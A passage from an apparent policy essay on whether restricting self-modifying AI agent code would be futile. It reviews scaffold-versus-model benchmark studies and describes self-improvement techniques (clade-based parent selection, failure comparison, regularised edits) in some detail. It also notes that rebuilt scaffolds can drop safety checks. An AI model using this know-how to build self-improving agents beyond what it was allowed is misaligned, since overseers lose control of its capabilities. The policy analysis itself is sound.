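| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

The numbers vary far more between models (rows) than between scaffolds (columns). Each scaffold came first with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh model. At the median, rerunning an agent changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Agents also edited much the same files after a scaffold swap as after a rerun.

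With only 45 tasks, even a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on most of the remaining SWE-bench Verified tasks as well. Averaged over those four, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. So very little of Claude Code's far larger codebase seems to help it fix bugs.

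Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its shell, or went back to a Claude Code release from a year earlier.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did make a difference. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, which ended 34 of its attempts, and all but one of those failed.

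With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs. On the larger set, the two were less than 2 points apart. A developer who tested only one model could have concluded that OpenCode was either the best or the worst scaffold, depending on the model.

Scaffolds had a clearer effect on cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Part of the reason is the fixed text that a scaffold sends with every call, which is about 16,600 tokens (word fragments) in Claude Code, compared with 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But for Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

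### METR's tests and SWE-Bench Pro V2

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, usually reports a model's time horizon. This is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop much like mini-SWE-agent's, and Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions, rates them and carries out the best one. Some readers suspected that these scaffolds made models look weaker than they are, since developers have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex.

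In February 2026, METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Neither difference was statistically significant. To estimate the role of chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%.

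The comparison may be slightly unfair to the commercial products, which people mostly use interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. METR thinks small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could improve both products moderately. The token limit probably mattered little, because raising it from 8 million to 32 million for Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

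Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models on the remaining 642 tasks, using three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi). Changing the scaffold moved GLM-5.3's score by at most 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by at most 1.7, but Inkling solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi.

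Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in success and failure came from each source:

- Differences between tasks accounted for 32%.
- Differences between models accounted for 2.7%.
- Differences between scaffolds accounted for 0.3%.
- Nearly all the rest was variation from one attempt to another.

The model's share is nine times the scaffold's, consistent with the third premise. It is still only 2.7%, even though the model is supposed to hold most of an agent's capability, because the three models performed so similarly on these tasks. Averaged over the scaffolds, they solved 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, and the variance of those three numbers (as fractions) is about 0.0015. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result with an overall success rate p is p(1 − p). Here p is 0.939, so the total is 0.057, and the model's share is 0.0015/0.057, or about 2.6%.

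If one of the models, Inkling, had solved only 50% of the tasks in every scaffold, the same calculation would attribute nearly a third of the variance to the model. The small share in the actual study therefore reflects the choice of models and isn't a general measure of how much models matter.

### Gaps of 34 points and more

The largest scaffold effects come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models in more than one scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the HAL team tested models on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One scaffold was SWE-agent, which was designed for such tasks, and the other was HAL Generalist, a scaffold for all kinds of work. HAL's leaderboard for these tasks, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, includes these results:

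| Model | SWE-agent | HAL Generalist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 points |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% | 34 points |
| o3 (medium effort) | 46% | 0% | 46 points |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 54% | 6% | 48 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 34% | 16 points |

Nearly all of these scores come from single runs. When the team ran Claude Opus 4.1 twice in SWE-agent, it scored 54% and 68%, so chance could explain a difference of 10 points or more, but it is unlikely to explain one of 34 points.

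A poor fit between model and scaffold more likely explains the most extreme results. o3 solved 23 of the 50 tasks in SWE-agent and none in HAL Generalist, where the run cost $586. Its weights were the same in both, so it was presumably still capable of fixing those 23 bugs. HAL Generalist requires the model to write every action as Python code, and some models may have had trouble with that format.

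The code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, called an adapter, can have an equally large effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Anyone who saw only the lower score would greatly underestimate both the scaffold and the model.

These gaps show that the scaffold matters, but they mostly show how much worse a model can perform in an unsuitable one. A code restriction would not force anyone to fix bugs with HAL Generalist while SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent were still available.

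A stronger example comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold HAL's team had built for the benchmark. The team reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried it in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors raised the second score to 95%, but the 36-point gap existed before the corrections.

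In this case, experts had designed the weaker scaffold for the benchmark. Claude Code also raised the scores of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, by 14 and 18 points, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in it than in CORE-Agent. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hold back stronger models. If tuning is the reason, it seems to matter less for fixing bugs, since Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hard tasks.

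### The pre-registered GAIA study

GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) studied the scaffold itself, with hypotheses and an analysis plan published before data collection. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each.

One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. Another, planner-actor-rater, had the model plan, act and then review the result in separate roles. In the third, planner-executor, the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out. These are the scores on the harder of the study's two levels, leaving out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface:

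| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus 4.7's scores differ by 28 points depending on the scaffold, the largest gap in the study. Counting the faulty attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, so its exact size is uncertain. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold, but the results did not support this prediction.

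However, the ReAct agents used a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and the difference between them was about 1 point for Opus, 3 to 4 points for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, 11 points for Gemini and 26 points for Haiku. Gemini did better with planner-executor and Haiku did much worse, so the structure of the loop can matter a good deal even with the same tools.

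Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have increased these differences. A model that can't reason before it acts could benefit more from a scaffold that makes it plan. Liu and Han found something similar with Qwen3.6. Without reasoning, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two scaffolds.

Models still made a bigger difference than scaffolds did. Within each scaffold, the best model beat the worst by 33 to 62 points, although the comparison includes Haiku, a much smaller model than the others.

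### Studies that find scaffolds matter more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest argument against the third premise in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They contend that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. They point out that the scaffold determines what information the model receives, how it is told about errors and whether it can try again, and that a stronger model can't make up for feedback it never receives.

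Zhang and colleagues take some of their evidence from HAL, whose gaps they describe as much larger than the spread between models in either scaffold. The leaderboard doesn't support this, because scores in SWE-agent alone range from 24% or lower to 72%, a spread of at least 48 points.

They also ran their own experiment, building three scaffolds of increasing sophistication and testing GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in each. Each pairing of model and scaffold had two runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scores were 8.5 to 13 points higher with the fullest scaffold than with the simplest, while models in the same scaffold differed by only 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

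Zhang and colleagues' design makes a high ratio more likely. They chose these models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard. The simplest scaffold couldn't retry a failed action or shorten its history, and every agent had to finish within 50 steps. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, so a 50-step limit could easily penalise an agent that solves tasks slowly.

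If Kimi K2.6 had scored 25 points lower in every scaffold, the differences between scaffolds would be unchanged, but the variance between models would be about 8.5 times the variance between scaffolds. A 25-point gap is roughly the one between Qwen3.6 and Opus 5.5 on Liu and Han's larger set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to comparable models and don't treat 7.8 as a universal figure. The third premise isn't limited to comparable models, so it and their result can both be right.

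*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from HAL's data on a wider range of models. Once the benchmark and the cost of a run were accounted for, knowing the scaffold improved predictions of an agent's accuracy more than knowing the model did. In the strongest cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

The calculation holds cost constant, so it measures value for money more than capability. Someone willing to pay for a strong model cares about the score it can reach, and a cheaper agent with the same score isn't more capable. Most of the comparisons are also between HAL Generalist and a scaffold designed for one benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a different baseline could have changed the results, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

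They conclude that if scaffolds matter this much, keeping them secure is "perhaps just as important as models themselves". But they add that a scaffold tailored to one model is less useful to someone who has only the code. A leaked scaffold is most useful when it works well with any model, and Liu and Han's results suggest that coding scaffolds of this kind are already free to download.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used HAL's data to test whether models rank in the same order under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. Models with similar scores can swap ranks after a shift of a few points, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that scaffolds have large effects. The estimates are also rough, because HAL used only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark.

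### Older models

HAL's bug-fixing results come from models released in 2025, and older models seem to have depended more on their scaffolds. In the SWE-bench Verified scores that Guo and colleagues collected, the gap between mini-SWE-agent and the developer's own scaffold shrinks with newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its developer's scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% and 72.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2%. Guo and colleagues caution that the developers' settings and numbers of retries weren't always the same, so part of each gap may not be due to the scaffold.

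High scores also leave less room for a scaffold to make a difference, but they can't fully explain the small gaps between scaffolds. Opus 5.5 failed 7 to 9 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could still have raised its score. The models' age doesn't fully explain the large gaps elsewhere either, because Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were recent when Starace tested them.

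The evidence supports the third premise well for fixing bugs with current models. Good scaffolds usually differ by less than 5 points, while models in the same scaffold can differ by 20 or more. The evidence is weaker for work such as web research and reproducing papers, where there are fewer careful comparisons and the scaffold has sometimes made a large difference.

### What these comparisons leave out

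None of these experiments included a self-modifying agent. Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode would probably all stay legal under a narrow restriction, so each is a candidate for S₀. Comparing them can't show how much better an agent might become after weeks of editing itself.

The gains from self-modification can be larger than the usual differences between production scaffolds. For example, ELITE's edits to mini-SWE-agent raised Opus 5.5's score by nearly 12 points on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Some of that gain may come from the benchmark's faulty tasks, since Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the repaired version in an unmodified mini-SWE-agent. Even so, equal scores from two ordinary scaffolds are not enough to show that every possible scaffold would score about the same.

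The benchmarks also consist of separate tasks, most of which take an agent minutes or hours. A scaffold that keeps records for months and coordinates hundreds of copies of a model might not improve a bug-fixing score but still allow the copies to finish a research project that a simple loop never could. Lawmakers who worry about recursive self-improvement have that kind of project in mind, and no study of scaffold swaps has measured performance on one.

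If the restricted code adds almost nothing to what a model can do, as the third premise holds, then the code posed little danger to begin with. This is awkward for people who use the premise to argue that a ban would be futile. In the earlier invented example, stopping 50 of 1,000 people prevented $5 million of harm. If all 1,000 could do 98% as much harm with mini-SWE-agent, keeping the restricted code from 50 of them would prevent only $100,000 of harm, and keeping it from all of them would prevent only $2 million.

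If most of an agent's capability lies in the model, the better objection to the ban is that it is unnecessary, because the self-modifying code adds so little. The complaint that coding assistants would defeat the ban is weaker, since nobody needs to regenerate such code and it would hardly matter if someone did.

If the code adds a lot to an agent's capability, the third premise is false and lawmakers have a reason to restrict the code. The futility argument then depends entirely on whether people can rebuild the code and would take the risk. A critic who doesn't know how much the code adds can still argue that a ban would achieve little either way. But evidence that the code adds little can't make people regenerating it a more serious problem, because it is also evidence that the code isn't very dangerous.

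## The reply that the danger lies in particular techniques

The futility argument treats a self-modifying agent as a program that people either have or must rebuild. One reply is that the danger lies in particular techniques rather than in the program itself. Whether an agent keeps improving or stalls depends on how it searches for better versions, and the idea behind that search may take up a single line of code. The DGM, for example, barely improved when it couldn't go back to old versions. Someone who asked a coding assistant for "a self-improving agent" might get a loop that always edits the latest version and never learn that a better rule existed.

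The reply is strongest when nothing in the program's behaviour shows that the right idea is missing. A loop with a poor rule runs without errors, and its score on its practice tasks may well rise. This happened in AgentSWE's optimisation tasks, where large gains in development mostly vanished on held-out cases. If a restriction could keep the better ideas from people, their agents would only seem to improve.

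### What counts as a technique

A technique is a method that can be described apart from any program that uses it. A programmer who had never seen the original code could implement the same procedure in another programming language from the description alone. "Keep every version that can still edit code, and let any of them become a parent" is a technique by this definition. Five hundred small fixes to a commercial scaffold are not, because only the code itself describes them completely.

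Settings are a harder case. Stopping a command after a set time is a technique, but the best time limit is a fact that someone has to find by trial. A description can therefore contain the whole technique and still leave the implementer some work.

Researchers have published several techniques for self-modifying agents since the DGM. Three of them change different parts of the DGM's loop: which agent becomes the parent, what information the parent gets before it edits itself, and which edits are kept.

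### Choosing a parent by its descendants

The DGM chooses parents largely by their own benchmark scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that these scores are a poor guide to which agents are worth developing. A mediocre agent's descendants may keep improving while a high scorer's do not. The measures that the DGM and SICA use had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants eventually performed.

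The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

rating of agent a = tests passed by a's clade / tests taken by a's clade

Suppose, with invented figures, that agent A passed 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants passed 30 of 80, while agent B passed 8 of 20 and its descendants passed 48 of 80. A's own score is higher, at 60% against 40%. But HGM favours B, because B's clade passed 56 of 100 tests and A's passed 42. This kind of rating correlated with long-run success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks.

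HGM chooses an agent by drawing a random number for each one from a distribution centred near its clade's rating, then taking the agent with the highest number. The more test results a clade has, the narrower its distribution. At the basic setting, B would beat A in about 98% of draws. For a clade with no tests yet, all numbers from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so it would beat B about 44% of the time. New lines therefore get a fair chance early on, and HGM makes the draws less random towards the end of the run.

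HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can give the next test to a more promising agent. The DGM tests every child on a fixed batch of tasks, even if the child fails the first nine.

On SWE-bench Verified, HGM's best agent scored 56.7%. Of the best agents from the DGM and SICA, one scored 53.3% and the other 50.0%, so HGM led by only two and four tasks out of the 60 used. SICA also hit repeated errors after using 45% of its budget and made no further changes. HGM's clearer benefit is efficiency, since it needed less than half the processor time.

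### Comparing failures before editing

In both the DGM and HGM, the log of one failed task prompts each edit. The failure may come from a flaw in the scaffold or from something odd about the task, and a single log often doesn't show which. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept HGM's way of choosing parents and added two kinds of comparison:

- **One agent on two tasks.** If the agent failed both tasks in the same way, the cause is probably in its scaffold.
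- **Two agents on one task.** If an agent from another line solved the task, its log shows what the failed agent could have done differently.

The failed agent reads both logs and writes its own edit, so no code passes between the two agents. If the archive contains nothing useful to compare, the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) uses only one log.

A simplified version of Liu and colleagues' mathematical model shows why comparing failures helps. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, and exactly one of them is faulty. After a single failure, any of the ten could be at fault, so a random guess is right a tenth of the time. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the fault must be in one of those two, and a guess is right half the time. The comparison narrows the agent's search without making it better at repairing faults.

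Liu and colleagues gave HGM and MGM the same starting agents, the same small open-weight model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 tests and 24 edits. They then tried the resulting scaffolds on other benchmarks and with other models:

| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, used in the search | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
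| SWE-bench Pro, with the scaffold from Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, with the scaffold from Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

MGM scored higher every time. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks out of 60, but its 15-point lead on Polyglot is less likely to be chance. However, in an ablation that removed the comparison between two agents, MGM scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below HGM's 77.9%. Either comparing an agent's own failures doesn't help by itself, or these scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeat runs.

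The 30-point gain in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro began at only 45.0% while the smaller Qwen3.6 scored 68.3% in the same starting scaffold. That scaffold probably suited DeepSeek-V4-Pro badly, and much of the gain may have come from fixing that. A person who lost access to MGM could perhaps get part of the same gain by switching to an ordinary scaffold that suits the model better.

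### Limiting edits to avoid overfitting

A system that tests itself on the same tasks in every round can end up learning those tasks instead of getting better in general. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses regularisation, the standard remedy in machine learning, which restricts how closely a system can fit the data it learns from. RRSI lets the agent change any part of its scaffold but limits the search in several ways.

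One limit is on the number of separate edits in a proposal. In round t of a run of T rounds, the limit is

b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

If the edit limit is set to fall from five to one over ten rounds, it reaches three by round 5. Early proposals can combine several changes, while later ones are small enough to show which change had which effect.

The other limits apply to what survives:

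- A second model reads each proposal before testing and rejects any that mentions particular tasks or answers.
- A new version can't score below the best so far by more than the normal variation between runs, which the researchers measure in advance.
- If a version costs more to run, its score has to rise enough to justify the expense.
- Parts that go several rounds without producing a gain go on a list for deletion.

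RRSI's largest gain was 14.1 points, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gain on the same tasks was 6.0 points. RRSI used these tasks to guide its search. On benchmarks it didn't use in the search, the largest gain was 4.7 points, on a set of office tasks called JobBench.

Neither figure measures the technique by itself, because a search without RRSI's limits also improves the scaffold. Xia, Han and colleagues ran that comparison with legal tasks guiding the search and three benchmarks of professional work held out:

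| Version | Legal tasks used in the search | Average on three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without the limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Search with RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The limits lowered the score on the search tasks by 2.3 points and raised it elsewhere by 3.3, with over a third fewer tokens. This is good evidence for the reply, because a person without the technique would have seen the higher score of 92.8 and had no reason to suspect that the new scaffold was barely better than the old one at anything else.

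### A published technique fits in a paragraph

The obvious objection is that all of these ideas are already published. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 works in the field, covers HGM's selection rule in two sentences. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes RRSI in a four-sentence paragraph. A coding assistant can read the full papers, which also give the formulas, and later models may have learned the ideas in training. A restriction meant to keep a published technique from people would have to cover papers and surveys as well as code, which would intrude much more on research and free speech.

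The four-sentence account of RRSI leaves out the model that screens proposals for references to particular tasks and the allowance for variation between runs. Someone working from that account would have the idea of limiting edits but not the whole method. They would only need to read the paper to find the rest.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, shows how quickly a description can turn into a program. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and a database of past versions supplies the starting points for new ones. AlphaEvolve improves algorithms rather than its own scaffold, so it isn't a self-modifying agent, but its loop is much like the DGM's. Google described it in a paper in mid-May 2025 but did not release the code.

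The repository for an open version, OpenEvolve, dates from May 15, 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its developer, codelion, announced it publicly on May 20 (*OpenEvolve*, 2025). A reimplementation that others could download thus took days rather than months.

Matching Google's results took longer. One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* explains that Google reported a total of 2.635, which became OpenEvolve's target. An early attempt came within 0.1% of that figure, with some manual prompting and a two-stage search. OpenEvolve's PyPI page now lists the published result as matched after 460 generations.

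In September 2025, another open system, Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, found a new best solution to the same problem after trying only 150 programs. Withholding the code therefore protected Google's lead on this problem for about four months at most.

The circle-packing result is easy to check because anyone can add up the radii. AlphaEvolve also improved Google's data-centre scheduling and the training of its Gemini models, but nobody outside the company could repeat those results without its systems. OpenEvolve is mainly evidence of what a skilled developer can do with a paper. It doesn't show that a model could do the same unaided, although a model that could would strengthen the objection.

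### Techniques that companies keep to themselves

The objection doesn't apply to an unpublished technique. A coding assistant can't look it up, and if its training data contains no similar idea, the assistant would have to invent the technique.

AI companies do seem to have knowledge of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR had access to internal training metrics, benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

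METR could still publish its main conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or three times, and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to verify, but defended redacting the details on commercial grounds and because competitors could use them to speed up their own research.

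This is evidence that Anthropic thinks it has secrets worth keeping, but not that those secrets are techniques in the sense used here. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redacted material included an analysis of what might hold back further acceleration. Knowing which part of the research process is the bottleneck would help a competitor decide where to spend money, but would not show it how to do anything new. Raw figures on training could help in the same way. Anthropic also has a commercial motive to treat as much as possible as sensitive, and METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it.

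METR's findings are also about developing new models, not about agents that edit their scaffolds. In the notation A = (S, M), the secrets probably concern the model M at least as much as the scaffold S. Researchers chose to publish the techniques behind HGM, MGM and RRSI, and nobody outside the labs knows whether better unpublished ones exist.

### How long a secret method lasts

A competitor doesn't have to steal a method if it can find the same one independently. Suppose that k groups are looking and that each has a probability of about λ per year of finding it. If they search independently, the average time until the first success is

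T = 1 / (kλ)

If ten groups each make the discovery at a rate of 0.1 a year, the first finds the method after one year on average. If AI doubled each group's rate, the average would fall to six months. These figures are invented, but they show that what happens after the discovery matters as much as its date. If the first group to succeed publishes the method, everyone has it after about six months, but if every group keeps its discoveries secret, any particular group still waits five years on average. Secrecy is therefore much better at delaying one small group than at delaying the whole field, as long as nobody publishes.

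Published work suggests that rediscovery is often quick. SICA and the DGM, which rest on much the same idea, came out a month apart. Xia, Han and colleagues cite two other projects, both from the summer of 2026, that addressed overfitting in self-edited scaffolds at about the same time as RRSI. One made performance on new tasks an explicit goal of the search, and the other kept a varied archive of scaffolds. Because these solutions differ, they are better evidence that several groups notice the same problem than that they arrive at the same technique.

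Many of the ideas also come from older work. HGM's random draws are a standard way of choosing between uncertain options, and its rule for when to create a new agent comes from a 2008 paper. RRSI adapts three textbook forms of regularisation. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* describes a fourth adaptation, SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of an agent's written instructions during training, much as the older method dropout switches off random parts of a neural network. A model trained on the standard methods could work through them and propose such adaptations itself.

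To discover a method, someone has to propose it and also recognise that it works. On 60 tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 6 points, which is as large as HGM's lead over the weaker of its two rivals. A model that came up with HGM's rule and tested it once could easily have discarded it. Readers of a paper therefore learn both the method and that it is worth pursuing.

Faster experiments reduce this advantage. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI assistance had led them to try far more ideas. A secret that once lasted because nobody had time to test the alternatives would now not last as long.

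No one seems to have measured how often a model can reinvent a particular technique. A simple test would be to give a model trained before October 2025 the DGM's code and logs, and count how often it proposes choosing parents by their descendants. A second test would be to give the model a budget for experiments and see whether it kept the idea. AgentSWE's builders had weak results at improving agents, which is a reason to expect modest success, but they had hours rather than months.

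### Unpublished methods and public repositories

The reply is a reasonable argument for guarding methods that are still secret. Cheap models are little help to a builder who lacks an essential idea until someone discovers or leaks it. Protecting such methods depends mostly on the companies' internal security and on decisions about what to publish. A code restriction would add little, since there is no public code to restrict and the companies already have commercial reasons to keep the methods secret.

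A law could make more difference where a company or university wants to publish. Google employs most of the researchers who wrote RRSI and allowed its publication. Liu and colleagues released MGM's code for research in isolated environments and discourage people from running its evolved scaffolds elsewhere, but they cannot enforce this.

Secrecy also makes a company harder to supervise. If AI research is speeding up as much as METR thinks, outsiders have a strong interest in seeing the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by showing the evidence to officials but not to competitors. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, argues that Congress should ask to see the full version and subpoena Anthropic for it.

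The case for banning public repositories is much weaker. HGM's code builds on the DGM's, so a person with a copy of the DGM could recover most of the technique by replacing the rule for choosing parents and the schedule of tests with those described in the paper. Removing the repository would slow that person down and lead to some failed attempts. It would be a bigger obstacle for people who can run a program but can't tell whether a rebuilt one is working.

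A rule against publishing new techniques would avoid this problem only if officials acted before the paper came out. They would then have to judge a method's danger from early results, which may be no clearer than HGM's lead of two to four tasks out of 60.

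## The reply that the danger lies in tooling and accumulated engineering

A paragraph may be enough to describe a technique, but a working agent also needs tooling: tests, isolated environments, evaluation sets and computing power. If many people have used the agent for a long time, its code also contains hundreds of small repairs that no paper describes. Someone defending a code restriction could appeal to the tooling or the repairs, but they support it to very different degrees.

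The tooling claim is that a scaffold is useless without the tools around it, so someone who regenerates the code still has no working agent. This is largely true, but someone who downloads the original code has the same problem. Restricting the repository makes the tools harder to get only if the repository includes them.

The argument is that a mature codebase contains many fixes that a quick rewrite would miss. If so, the original is more useful than the rewrite, and a restriction hinders even people who can rebuild the agent. How much it hinders them depends on how much the fixes improve the agent.

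### What fills a commercial scaffold

Two weeks after Claude Code's source leaked, Liu, Zhao and colleagues published an analysis of its design, *Dive into Claude Code* (2026). VILA-Lab's code repository for the study classes only 1.6% of the program as "AI decision logic", which would be about 8,000 of its 512,000 lines. The rest handles permissions, context, tool-call routing and error recovery.

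The 1.6% is a rough estimate, and some of the other 98.4% can also add to capability. Context management and error recovery can help an agent fix a bug, especially on a long job, though a permission check doesn't. Line counts don't show which code improves results and which protects the user.

Someone rewriting an agent in a hurry would probably leave out the protective code first. Early claw-code, for example, lacked safety checks that Claude Code applies to shell commands. A quick rewrite may therefore be about as capable as the original but less safe to run.

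Good designs also spread between products. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eight scaffolds twice, about ninety days apart. Between the two readings, Codex copied Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, which are points where users can insert their own commands, and added a way to import Claude Code sessions. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, became able to read Claude Code's plugin format. Restricting one scaffold would leave many of its design choices in use in competing products.

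### Bug repair and whole programs

If accumulated engineering matters, a large scaffold should beat a small one that runs the same model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode using ten open-weight models, five Qwen and five DeepSeek. The tasks were 300 bug repairs from SWE-bench Pro, 70 program rebuilds from ProgramBench, and the 54 tasks of GitTaskBench, which require an agent to use an existing code repository.

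On bug repair, OpenCode's lead shrank as the Qwen models improved, from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of the tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the weakest models can't use a complex scaffold, while the strongest can solve many of the tasks without one.

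The narrowing for Qwen is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lead fell only from 18 tasks to 8. If swapping scaffolds changes the outcome of about 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found on another benchmark, each lead has a standard error of about 2 points, so the drop of 3.3 points could easily be chance. But older scores that Hu and colleagues took from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard show a bigger change. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.

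The pattern was nearly the reverse on the other two benchmarks. When rebuilding programs, weaker models did no better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, and only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently benefited from OpenCode's larger scaffold. Results on GitTaskBench were similar, although somewhat older models also benefited.

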